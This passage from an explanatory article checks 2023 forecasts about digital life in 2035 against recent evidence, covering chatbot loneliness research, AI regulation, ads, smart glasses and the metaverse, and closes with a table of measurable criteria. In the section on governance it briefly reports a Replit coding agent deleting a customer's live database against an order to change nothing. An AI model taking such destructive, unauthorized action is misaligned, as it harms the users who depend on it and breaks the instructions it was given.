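The 27% figure can't show harm, because the survey recorded how people used chatbots at one point in time and not how that use affected them. Some people may turn to chatbots because they are lonely. The conversations may help some users and replace phone calls to friends for others. All three patterns could produce the same figure. The center also reports that nearly two-thirds of US adults expect AI to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking, but that is another forecast.

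For the controlled trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot.

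The trial does not establish that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation but the participants decided how long to chat. A survey would have the same problem. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so without a comparison group it also leaves open whether chatbots make people lonelier on average. The link is still a reason to watch heavy users, but four weeks is a short period for testing a forecast about how a society changes over a decade.

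### Governance and human-centered development

Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, wrote in the 2023 report that the world was "woefully unprepared" to govern AI. Lawmakers have since done more than his remark might suggest. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its obligations for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The United States has no comparable federal law, but California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

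The experts worried that regulation would not keep up with technology, and passing a law does not show that it has. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which had been due to apply from August 2026. The technology kept developing in the meantime. A fair test would consider how many violations regulators found, how long they took to act, and whether companies changed their products as a result.

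Respondents also feared that profit would keep shaping the design of digital systems. David Clark of MIT wrote that the best thing that could happen was for application providers to give up advertising and charge their users. OpenAI instead began showing ads to some ChatGPT users in the United States in early 2026. Respondents feared runaway systems too. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have sometimes exceeded their instructions. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database despite an order to change nothing.

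### A likely miss, and six forecasts to check in 2035

One forecast in the 2023 report, that work would move into the metaverse (shared virtual worlds that people usually enter through a headset), looks likely to fail. Meta, which renamed itself after the idea in 2021, closed its virtual meeting-room app, Horizon Workrooms, in February 2026 and stopped selling the business versions of its headsets. Majorities in two of the early canvassings made a similar forecast for 2020, which proved wrong. A light, cheap headset could still change this by 2035, but employers would also need a reason to prefer it to a video call.

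There is more evidence for the overview's prediction that people would wear smart eyewear. EssilorLuxottica, which makes AI glasses with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. These glasses give wearers a camera and an assistant but don't place them in a virtual world, so the sales are not evidence that people want to work in one.

The table lists six forecasts, each with a possible criterion for deciding whether it came true. The thresholds are judgment calls, and the forecasters might reasonably prefer different ones.

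| Forecast for 2035 | Evidence by December 2026 | Measurement that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces "wonder drugs" | Rentosertib is in Phase 3 after a promising trial with 71 patients | US or EU regulators have approved at least ten drugs for which AI proposed the molecule, each after a successful Phase 3 trial |
| Falsehoods drown out basic facts | 13.9% of chatbot answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated; more persuasive models tended to be less accurate | The share of adults who correctly answer a fixed set of factual questions, in random-sample surveys, falls by at least 10 points from 2027 to 2035 |
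| AI causes massive unemployment | A 13% relative fall in employment for workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed occupations; no clear disruption overall | The employment rate of Americans aged 25–54, about 80% in 2025, averages below 70% in 2035, with the largest falls in the most exposed occupations |
| Surveillance makes privacy much harder to keep | Internet freedom worsened in 28 countries and improved in 17 | The average score on Freedom House's question about state surveillance is at least a fifth lower in 2035 than in 2023, for the same countries |
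| Digital technology deepens isolation | 27% of online US adults have significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots; heavy users are lonelier, for unclear reasons | In a year-long trial, people randomly assigned to go without chatbots end up less lonely than people who keep using them |
| Work moves into the metaverse | Meta has closed its virtual meeting-room app | Time-use surveys show Americans spending at least 10% of their working hours in virtual worlds |
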